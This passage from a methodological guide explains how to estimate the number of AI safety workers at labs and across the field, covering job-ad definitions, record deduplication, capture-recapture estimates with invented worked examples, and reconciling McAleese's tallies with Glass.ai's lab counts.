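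Her data also depend on what 80,000 Hours chooses to list. In March 2026, it listed 30 open roles in safety, policy and security at OpenAI. Later that year, it listed 28 at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic. These counts include only jobs that its staff found and were willing to recommend, so an analyst with a different view of what reduces risk would get different numbers.

This makes trends hard to interpret. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had seen fewer ads for safety jobs at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. But in 2024 it had become stricter about OpenAI, listing only security jobs and direct safety work, which could explain some of the fall. Across all employers, its AI listings rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, perhaps partly because it had become better at finding jobs.

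Other figures are less useful. A blog post, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, sorts ads using an AI coding tool but puts AI safety, trust and safety, and ordinary security in one category. Job aggregators also report different totals. In early June 2026, refresh.cv showed 379 open roles at Anthropic, and a day later hotfix.jobs showed 627. An analyst can't use either number to calculate the share of safety roles without knowing how the site handles duplicates and expired ads.

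### One careers page under three definitions

Anthropic's own list avoids some of these problems. The table sorts the 436 ads from April 2026 by job title, using the narrow, middle and broad definitions of safety work. Each row includes the ads in the row above.

| Definition | Ads included | Number | Share of all ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment, interpretability and honesty research | 6 | 1.4% |
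| Middle | Also red-teaming, safeguards and related programme managers | 36 | 8.3% |
| Broad | Also security | 62 | 14.2% |

The broad share is ten times the narrow one. Both also depend on smaller decisions about which ads to count. Two of the six narrow ads are expressions of interest, and leaving them out would cut the narrow share to 0.9%. The security ads in the broad share include openings for an IT support engineer and a campus security manager, which have little to do with AI safety.

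The list may also be incomplete, because it has no ads for policy staff or recruiters and the March copy had both. Adding policy jobs would raise the broad share, but the analyst would then have to decide whether roles such as Anthropic's state and local affairs lead for the Midwest count as safety staff.

Applying these shares to the whole workforce assumes that Anthropic was hiring for each kind of work in proportion to the staff it already had, and its growing interest in salespeople suggests that it wasn't. On that assumption, the three shares would give roughly 50, 280 or 480 people out of about 3,400 employees in late April, a total that itself assumes Anthropic grew steadily over the year to September 2026.

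### What ads are good for

Job postings show what people do much better than profiles do. Anthropic's posting for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes running machine-learning experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems, but the person hired may write only "member of technical staff" on their profile.

OpenAI's job ads also connect the vague title "Researcher" to particular teams. *Researcher, Alignment* is for the Alignment team, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* is for the Preparedness team, and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* is for a team that tries to detect unsafe behaviour while a model is still in training. An analyst could search profiles for such team names to find people whom a search for "safety" misses. She should save dated copies of the ads, because a lab can close or rename a team or remove an ad.

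The requirements in a job posting can reveal a weakness in other methods. OpenAI tells applicants for *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* that they don't need earlier experience in safety or alignment. Someone hired for that role might have no safety papers and no previous safety job, so an analyst who looked for either would miss her.

New job ads can also show a change in priorities before it appears in profiles or papers. OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. This one ad shows that OpenAI wanted someone to work on the subject, but not how much effort the company will put into it.

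The March list had ads for Anthropic fellows in AI safety and AI security. By April the company was also advertising for fellows in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, so an analyst could no longer assume that every Anthropic fellow worked on safety or security.

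## Counting each person once and estimating who is missing

Profiles, team pages, author lists and job postings each reveal safety staff whom the other sources miss. An analyst who combines them will find more people, but some will appear several times. *Deduplication* means finding the records that refer to the same person and counting that person once. The overlap between two lists also gives some indication of how many people are on neither.

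### How one person becomes two

Some people are correctly listed in more than one place. A researcher may work on both an interpretability team and a red team, so adding up the lab's team rosters would count her twice. A fellow at MATS may have a mentor at Google DeepMind and a PhD supervisor at a university, and all three organisations may list her. Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic halfway through a two-year author count may have papers from both.

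Other duplicates exist only in the records, as with Mia and Amelia Glaese in OpenAI's author lists.

Whether a repeat is an error depends on what the analyst wants to count. A professor who splits her week evenly between Oxford and a lab adds one to the headcount of each. Both headcounts are right, but their sum counts her twice. Counting full-time equivalents avoids this, because she adds 0.5 in each place.

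### Duplicates in McAleese's tallies

McAleese's 2022 tally originally had a separate entry for people who posted on the Alignment Forum. A reader checked eight of the forum's leading authors that year and found that four or five were already counted under their employers, including Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind.

McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about the previous six months. He replaced the forum's entry with a category of about 80 people who didn't work at any of the other organisations he listed, such as independent researchers, students and people on training programmes. But the post's estimate of the field's growth still uses a table with 50 people under the Alignment Forum.

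Readers also found smaller overlaps. Andrew Critch was one of the researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and one of the two people at the start-up Encultured AI. One of the five people on a relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was already in the count for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The 2025 tally listed Apart Research, a safety research group, twice, once with 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and once with 40. A reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers, and McAleese replied that it was probably a mistake. The corrected table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a single row with 30 FTEs. Its rows now add to 629, but the stated total is still 645.

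Epoch AI is in both the technical table (5 FTEs) and the non-technical table (20 FTEs), and both describe its work as forecasting. McAleese may have divided one group of staff between the tables or counted some of them twice. Readers can't check, because the tables don't name the staff.

### Matching records

An analyst can look for duplicates in a list of names by comparing records in pairs. She has to allow for initials, nicknames and different spellings, which makes false matches more likely. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) links doctoral graduates to their later papers and treats names such as Robert and Bob as equivalent. Of the 379,175 possible links in its training data, 51,132, or 13%, were true matches. A single lab has far fewer people who share a name, but the analyst still needs evidence other than the name.

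Suppose a 2025 paper from a lab lists "J. Park" as an author, and Jiwoo Park's profile shows that she has worked there since 2024. They are probably the same person. If her profile shows that she joined in 2026, the author is probably someone else. But a match becomes more likely again if "J. Park" and Jiwoo Park have both written papers with the same three colleagues.

For long lists, a program can turn this evidence into a score. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) matches about 310,000 US academics to author profiles in OpenAlex, the open database of research papers, using this formula:

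score = name + 0.3 × institution + 0.25 × affiliation + 0.1 × discipline + 0.1 × output

Each term measures how well the two records agree. About 2.8% of the academics had no plausible match.

An analyst studying one lab would need different weights, because everyone there has the same employer and many work in the same field. Dates and co-authors would be more informative. She should also be careful with affiliations copied from a database. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found author profiles in OpenAlex that listed dozens of institutions, many with no connection to the author. Borrego's profile had eight incorrect past institutions, and Urbano's had 11.

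A person then has to check the doubtful pairs. According to *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), human review is still the usual standard for judging matches, but it takes a lot of work. This is a serious problem for a national statistics office with millions of records, but for a lab with 40 doubtful pairs, the review would take a little over three hours at five minutes per pair.

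The analyst won't always be able to tell whether two names belong to the same person. If she has 150 names and can't decide about eight pairs, she can report a total of 142 to 150.

### What each matching error costs

*Data linkage in medical research* distinguishes two kinds of error. A *missed match* leaves one person's records separate, which makes the count too high, and a *false match* joins two people's records, which makes it too low.

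Matching author records can split one person into several or merge several people into one, and both errors can be large. *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) tests several matching methods against ORCID, a system that gives each researcher a unique identifier. In one dataset, a matching program split some people's records and counted 136,866 authors as 178,559, an overcount of 30%. In another, matching by surname and first initial merged different people and counted 130,712 authors as 109,410, an undercount of 16%. Using all initials reduced the undercount to 12%.

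OpenAlex also has many split records. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of computer scientists' careers, classifies about 15% of the authors it tracks as having multiple OpenAlex profiles. An analyst who counts profiles would therefore count some researchers more than once.

Matching errors can also distort a comparison between labs. *Reflections on modern methods* explains that linkage errors generally cause more bias when they are related to what a study measures. If one lab has more researchers with common surnames, a rule based on initials will merge more of its staff and make its safety team look smaller by comparison.

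### Estimating the people on neither list

Even a list without duplicates leaves out people who appear in none of the sources. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another group. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about two-thirds of all the fish. An analyst can use this method, called *capture-recapture*, with two lists of people.

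In an invented example, a lab has 120 people on a profile list of safety staff, 90 on an author list and 60 on both. The merged list has 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 names. Since 60 of the 90 authors are on the profile list, that list seems to include two-thirds of the safety staff. The estimated total is therefore 120 ÷ (2/3) = 180, so about 30 people are on neither list.

This is the same reasoning as the earlier correction for recall, with the author list as the test. Chapman's formula makes a small adjustment that reduces bias when the lists are short:

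N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of people on both. For the invented lab:

N = (121 × 91) ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 180

The 95% interval is about 161 to 198, accounting only for sampling error. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies the same formula to two medical databases to estimate the number of infections.

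The formula needs a second list with people on it, but the Future of Life Institute's collection of papers provides no names for xAI. This makes n₂ and m both zero, so the formula returns the number of people on the profile list. That result gives no information about who is missing, though it could be mistaken for evidence that nobody is.

### Correct matches and a closed population

Capture-recapture assumes, among other things, that the analyst has matched the records correctly. Matching errors affect the estimate more than they affect the merged list.

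| Matching of the two lists | People found on both | Merged list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matches correct | 60 | 150 | 180 |
| 10 matches missed | 50 | 160 | 215 |
| 10 false matches added | 70 | 140 | 154 |

Ten missed matches add only ten names to the merged list, but they raise the estimate by about 35. The missed matches make the overlap look smaller, so the profile list seems to include a smaller share of the staff than it does.

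The method also assumes a *closed population*, meaning that nobody joins or leaves between the two lists. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* met this assumption easily because it counted people who had already died. The assumption is much harder to meet for AI labs, because a profile list may describe one day in September, while an author list covers papers from the previous two years, including some by people who have since left.

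Suppose 20 of the 90 authors had left before the analyst collected the profiles. They would not be on a correct list of current staff, but the calculation would count them as employees whom the profile search missed. Removing them lowers the estimate from 180 to 140. The same would happen if those 20 were still at the lab but worked mainly on something other than safety. The analyst therefore has to choose one date and one definition of a safety researcher, then check everyone on both lists against them.

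New staff are less of a problem if the analyst wants the current total. They may not have published yet, but that alone doesn't bias the estimate if they are as likely as their colleagues to be on the profile list. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains the general rule that differences in how easy people are to find don't bias the estimate if they affect only one of two otherwise independent lists.

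### Why the same people appear on both lists

The differences usually affect both lists. A researcher who gives talks and looks for collaborators has reasons to keep her profile up to date and to publish. Someone who works on a confidential project may have a vague profile and no papers. At a fast-growing lab, many new employees will also be missing from both lists because they haven't updated their profiles or had time to publish.

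This violates the method's most difficult assumption, that the lists are independent. If being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that this often happens in public health and demography.

The next table shows how large the error could be. It divides an invented lab's safety staff into people who are easy to find and people who are hard to find. Within each group, the two lists are independent.

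| Group | Real number | On the profile list | On the author list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Hard to find | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| All safety staff | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The analyst sees only the last three figures in the bottom row, which are the same as in the original example, so she again estimates 180. The lab really has 250 safety staff, well outside the interval of 161 to 198, because that interval doesn't allow for the lists being related.

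An analyst can also create this problem herself. Papers are a good way to find out what a member of technical staff works on, so she might use them to decide who belongs on the profile list. If she added 20 of the 120 people only because she had seen their papers, all 20 would be on both lists. Without them, the profile list would have 100 people, 40 of whom would also be on the author list, and the estimate would be 223. She can avoid this by finishing her classification of the profiles before she looks at the author list.

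Two lists can also overlap less than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate too high. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) compares Polish job advertisements from public employment offices with those from a commercial website. Employers who used the public offices were less likely to pay to advertise on the website, so few appeared in both.

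Something similar could happen at a lab if researchers relied on their publication lists while engineers kept LinkedIn profiles and never published. But at most fast-growing labs the overlap is probably too large, because so many new staff are missing from both sources. In that case, 180 is better treated as a low estimate than as the middle of the likely range.

### What a third list adds

Dividing the staff into groups and making a separate estimate for each can reduce the error. In the table above, the simple calculation gives 90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100 people who are easy to find and 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 who are hard to find, for a correct total of 250. A real analyst wouldn't know which group each person belonged to. She could group people by job type or time at the company instead, but this would remove only part of the error.

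A third list can help show whether the first two are related. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. At a lab, the third could be a complete team page.

Suppose the page names 40 safety staff, and the analyst finds that:

- 16 are on both the profile list and the author list
- 8 are only on the profile list
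- 6 are only on the author list
- 10 are on neither

Of the 24 people with profiles, 67% have signed a paper, compared with 38% of the 16 without profiles. The odds ratio is (16 × 10) ÷ (8 × 6), or about 3.3. It would be 1 if the lists were independent. The analyst originally estimated that 30 people were on neither list. Multiplying by 3.3 raises that estimate to 100 and the total to 250.

This works perfectly here because the numbers are invented. In practice, a sample of 40 is very small, and sampling error alone would give a range of about 27 to 375 for the number of people on neither list. Members of a team with its own public page may also be easier to find than other safety staff.

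Nobody appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI safety staff. The closest example from another profession may be *Estimate General Practitioners Active Supply in Iran* (Shokri, Akbari-Sari and colleagues, 2019), which used three data sources to estimate the number of family doctors.

AI Watch, a website that records people and organisations working on AI safety, could provide another list for a similar study. Its creators found people informally, and they think those still missing are mostly individual researchers, because the site already covers the main organisations. But a site can include an organisation without including everyone who works there. AI Watch's list may also overlap too much with the others if its contributors used the same team pages and papers.

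Adding more lists doesn't account for people who have no chance of appearing on any of them. If the invented lab had another 50 safety engineers with no profiles, papers or team page listing, every number in the calculation would stay the same.

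## Reconciling lab counts with tallies of the whole field

Stephen McAleese's 2022 and 2025 tallies of the whole field list the big labs separately, so readers can compare them with Glass.ai's count. The two sources appear to disagree widely. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, and Glass.ai found 119 people there six months later.

### McAleese's two totals

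In 2022, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He listed the organisations that did such work and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, with lower and upper bounds. The estimates add up to 277 technical researchers (99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (41 to 203), which he rounded to 300 and 100.

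By September 2025, McAleese's estimate was about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical FTEs working on subjects such as policy and advocacy. One copy of his post gives 620 active technical FTEs, while the other gives 604 because he had corrected a duplicate entry for Apart Research. Both exclude 25 FTEs at three groups that had closed. The entries in the corrected table add up to 604, so that is the better figure to use.

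The 2022 and 2025 lists cover different people, so the technical field's apparent doubling in three years is not a reliable measure of its growth. Roughly 80 independent researchers, students and trainees made up 29% of the 2022 total. The 2025 table has no such category, although it lists a few individuals and training programmes by name, and this omission makes growth look slower than it was. The table also adds organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, which makes growth look faster. One is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs in the table.

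McAleese told a reader in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he estimated the number for each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and what it had produced, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and publications. He included teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

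That is a reasonable way for one person to cover about 70 organisations, but the guesses must vary a lot in quality. McAleese's 2022 ranges showed that he was much less sure about the labs than about small non-profits. The 2025 table has no ranges, so its estimates of 10 for Redwood Research and 40 for Anthropic look equally certain.

### The same labs in both counts

| Lab | McAleese 2022, technical | McAleese 2025, technical | McAleese 2025, non-technical | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
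|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | No entry | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | 10 | Part of 254 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | 10 | Part of 254 |
| xAI | No entry | No entry | No entry | Part of 254 |
| Meta | No entry | 5 | No entry | Not covered |

Three labs appear in both McAleese's 2025 tally and Glass.ai's count. McAleese counts 85 technical FTEs at those three, or 105 including the non-technical staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Glass.ai counts 373 people at the three labs and xAI combined.

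Much of the gap comes from how each count defines safety staff. Glass.ai used a broad definition, according to Mint, while McAleese's technical figures cover research teams. Among Anthropic's job advertisements in April 2026, the broad definition gave about ten times as many safety jobs as the narrow one. Even a fivefold difference among its staff would more than account for the gap between 40 and 119.

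Anthropic also grew between the two dates, by about 58% if the growth reported in its prospectus was steady. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) reproduces Revelio Labs headcount estimates that rise 59%, from 2,403 in the third quarter of 2025 to 3,830 in the first quarter of 2026. The site is a weak source because it gives Anthropic's annual growth as 13.4% when its own figures give 143%, and its totals are well above what the prospectus implies. Still, its growth rate for those months is close to the one from the prospectus. If the number of safety researchers grew at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become about 63 by March.

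That leaves 56 of Glass.ai's 119 people to cover everyone at Anthropic who works on safeguards, security, policy or user protection, plus the fellows and bug bounty participants, which seems very few. Sci-Tech Today reports 89 hires in policy, legal and safeguards roles in 2026 alone, though some will be lawyers and many probably joined after March. If McAleese's 40 was about right, Glass.ai probably missed a good many people, as Anthropic complained. If Glass.ai was about right, McAleese's figure may have been too high, or research teams may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company. Given the definitions used, the two numbers are surprisingly close.

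The difference between FTEs and people probably matters less. McAleese counted teams that work full time on safety, so one person is usually one FTE. Glass.ai's total could include people who contribute very little time, such as bug bounty participants. Neither source measures the contribution of engineers on product teams who sometimes work on safety. McAleese acknowledged that there could be many of them and that they could significantly raise a lab's true FTE figure.

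Including xAI probably adds only a few people, given the four FTEs it reported in 2025.

The gap is wider at OpenAI and Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. Excluding xAI's four, Glass.ai found about 250 people at these two labs, 5.6 times McAleese's 45 technical FTEs, compared with a ratio of 3.0 at Anthropic. Growth is unlikely to explain this, because Anthropic was growing exceptionally fast and should have had the wider gap. Adding the 20 non-technical FTEs lowers the ratio for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to 3.8, so policy staff account for part of the gap. These two companies may also employ more people to protect the users of their consumer products.

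McAleese's figures for them may also have been too low, because research agendas and publications don't reveal staff who never publish. His figure of 15 for OpenAI looks particularly doubtful, since it would mean fewer than two people for each of the eight safety subteams and projects that the company listed in 2026. Some of the eight may have been new, and some may not be research teams, but 15 still looks like a low estimate.

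### What happens when one figure replaces the other

Someone who trusts Glass.ai more than McAleese might be tempted to put its count into his total:

604 − 85 + 373 = 892

With the uncorrected copy of the post, the same calculation gives 620 − 85 + 373 = 908. Neither total is meaningful, because the 373 are people at four labs in March 2026 under a broad definition, while the other 519 are technical FTEs in September 2025 under a narrower one. A security engineer would be counted at OpenAI but not in the same job at a non-profit.

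The swap would also give a false picture of where safety researchers work. The three labs' share would rise from 14% of technical FTEs in McAleese's table to 42% of the hybrid total. A funder who saw the higher figure might conclude that companies do nearly half of the field's technical research and that non-profits need more support, even though most of the change came from counting different kinds of job.

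Adding McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs to the 892 could also count some people twice. His non-technical table includes ten people at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind, whom Glass.ai may already have found.

### Who is missing from the field total

The most important criticism of the 2025 tally came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He argued that McAleese had estimated the number of people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, which is much smaller than the number of people who work on AI safety. A computer science professor may spend most of her time making models robust without calling it AI safety. The tally also includes some people at safety organisations who don't do safety work, but the researcher expected that it left out more people than it wrongly included.

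McAleese agreed, saying that he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field and that the tally would miss someone who split her time between ordinary language-model research and alignment. The researcher also thought that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical table includes one research group in China, at Peking University, and has no entry for Z.ai, which has since reported having a safety team.

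Adding organisations would not by itself make the total reliable, because some existing entries are wrong too. Three readers commented on organisations they worked at or seemed to know about:

| Organisation | Table | McAleese | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Technical | 10 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | Technical | 30 | More than 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Non-technical | 25 | About 6 |

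The reader at the Leverhulme Centre said that its staff work on many questions about AI, and that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks from very advanced systems. A quarter of 25 is about six.

McAleese's three figures add up to 65, and the readers' figures add up to at least 64. The errors almost cancel in the combined total, but not within each table. The two technical entries rise from 40 to at least 58, while the non-technical entry falls by about three-quarters. If the same pattern held elsewhere, McAleese's total of 1,100 could be roughly right even though his split into 600 and 500 was not. Three examples are too few to establish that, especially because people are more likely to comment on a number that looks wrong.

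These corrections are more useful for checking the method than for replacing individual figures. The Google DeepMind figure of 40 came from a commenter who wrote "I think" and did not define the safety team. Putting it into the table would improve one entry based on a single remark and leave other entries with the same problem unchanged. A better use of the comment is to widen the range for every large lab.

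### Does the tally keep missing people?

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen. The 2022 post implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post implied more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese was gradually discovering people who had been in the field for years. If so, he would later find more who were already there in 2025. Based on the size of past revisions, the reader thought the true number of technical FTEs might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or about 900 to 1,200.

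McAleese said the revisions came from including more organisations, as the reader suspected, and from changing how he estimated their past size. In 2022, he assumed that each organisation had started with about one person and grown steadily to its current size, but in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size. His 2025 figures therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded.

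The 2025 table makes it possible to separate the two reasons. Organisations that existed by 2016 have 108 FTEs in the table, and under the new assumption they already had all 108 in 2016. The old assumption was that each organisation started at one FTE and grew steadily until 2025 or until it closed, which would give the same organisations about 34 FTEs in 2016. That is below 50, so the change of assumption can explain the whole revision for 2016. The tally may still be missing half the field, but the rising estimates are not good evidence that it is.

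The new assumption also affects McAleese's growth rate. A third reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Starting from too high a number makes later growth look slower, so his estimate of 21% a year for technical FTEs is probably too low for the organisations he lists.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

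McAleese suspected early on that his method missed many academics. In 2024, a forum user called Vaipan asked what had happened to the claim that only 400 people worked on AI safety. McAleese suggested applying the 28% annual growth from his 2022 model, which would give about 580 after a year and a half. He added that academic research had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the real number could be much higher.

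Some later estimates are much higher. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours cites McAleese's total of 1,100 but thinks it may be an undercount, for the same reason as the researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, and notes that not all of them work specifically on the risk of AI systems seeking power. The article gives no calculation or range.

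Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar answer to a reader of his newsletter. He was fairly confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people worked on misalignment, based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record), but these had not been published.

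Totals of 1,100 and a few thousand don't necessarily conflict, because McAleese's tally covers named organisations, while the higher estimates try to include people outside them. But the number of extra people is estimated from general knowledge of the field rather than counted from a list, so no one can check whether it is 500 or 3,000. No comparable organisation-by-organisation tally for 2026 appears to exist.

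Vague estimates can gain unsupported precision when people repeat them. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* claims that about 2,000 to 3,500 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety research in 2025, citing the 80,000 Hours article. That article contains neither those numbers nor the words "full time", and it refers to work on major AI risks, a broader category than safety research. An automated check of the wiki's sources in April 2026 rated the claim as only partly supported. The check noted the difference in the kind of work and a doubt about the date, but missed the invented range.

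80,000 Hours started from McAleese's 1,100 and judged it too low, and the wiki turned that judgement into a range, so the three figures are not independent evidence for a total of about 2,000. It is worth checking whether each estimate contains data the others lack before comparing them.

### An earlier attempt to combine estimates

80,000 Hours showed its working in 2022, when it combined three estimates of the field. Its author described the method in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. Each estimate of technical FTEs had a mean and a 90% interval:

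| Basis | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed on AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 |
| An estimate by Gavin Leech that included academic work | 580 | 125–1,848 |
| McAleese's 2022 tally, slightly recategorised | 267 | 110–552 |

Before combining them, the author adjusted the estimates to a common definition. People who were still training for a safety career did not count, and neither did engineers whose systems safety researchers might use but who had not built them mainly for that purpose. The author then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

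∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

An ordinary average would give 348. The geometric mean is lower because it gives less weight to one very large estimate, which makes sense when estimates may be off by a factor of several rather than by a fixed number of people. With governance and strategy work included, the result was about 400 FTEs (90% interval 200 to 1,000).

This approach is better than inserting one source's number into another because it applies one definition throughout and keeps the uncertainty. But the three estimates overlap in what they cover and probably share some errors. AI Watch and McAleese both relied heavily on what organisations published about their staff, so averaging their estimates can't account for people missing from both. The estimate that involved the most effort to include academics was more than twice as high as either of the others.

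The same author estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles such as support, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Including them would triple the total, so the choice between counting researchers and counting all staff matters as much for the whole field as it does for a lab.

### Putting a lab count into a field total

A sound combination takes five steps:

1. Choose one date, one definition and one unit for the whole table.
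2. Adjust the entries that don't match, or leave them out and explain why.
3. Replace whole entries. If the new lab count includes policy staff, remove the lab's old entries from both the technical and the non-technical tables.
4. Remove people who appear under two organisations, such as fellows whom both a lab and a training programme list.
5. Combine the ranges as well as the central estimates.

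Suppose an analyst wants the number of technical FTEs in March 2026. She can't use Glass.ai's figure of 373 directly, because Olson published no breakdown separating researchers from other safety staff. In this invented example, she instead counts technical researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and estimates 180 FTEs, with a range of 130 to 270.

She takes McAleese's 604 and removes the 90 FTEs at the labs he lists, which leaves 514. To bring these forward six months, she applies his growth rate of 21% a year and gets 514 × √1.21 ≈ 565. Because of the missing academics, she gives this figure a lopsided range of 450 to 900. She also estimates that 15 FTEs appear under both a lab and another organisation, with a range of 5 to 30. Her central estimate is:

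180 + 565 − 15 = 730

The simplest way to get a range is to add up all the low values and all the high values, as McAleese did for his 99 to 558 in 2022. Here that gives 550 to 1,165. It is too wide if the errors are unrelated, since every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction at once. For unrelated errors, she can square the distance from each central estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root:

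distance down = √(50² + 115² + 15²) ≈ 126

distance up = √(90² + 335² + 10²) ≈ 347

This gives a range of about 600 to 1,080. The same method narrows McAleese's 2022 range from 99–558 to about 200–375. The right range is usually somewhere between the wide one and the narrow one, because some errors affect many entries together. For example, if his definition of a safety researcher was too strict at one university, it was probably too strict at the others.

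Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of 730 comes from outside the labs. If every lab published an exact count and these added up to 180, the range would narrow only from about 600–1,080 to about 610–1,070. Someone who mainly wants to know the size of the field would learn more from a careful count of university researchers.
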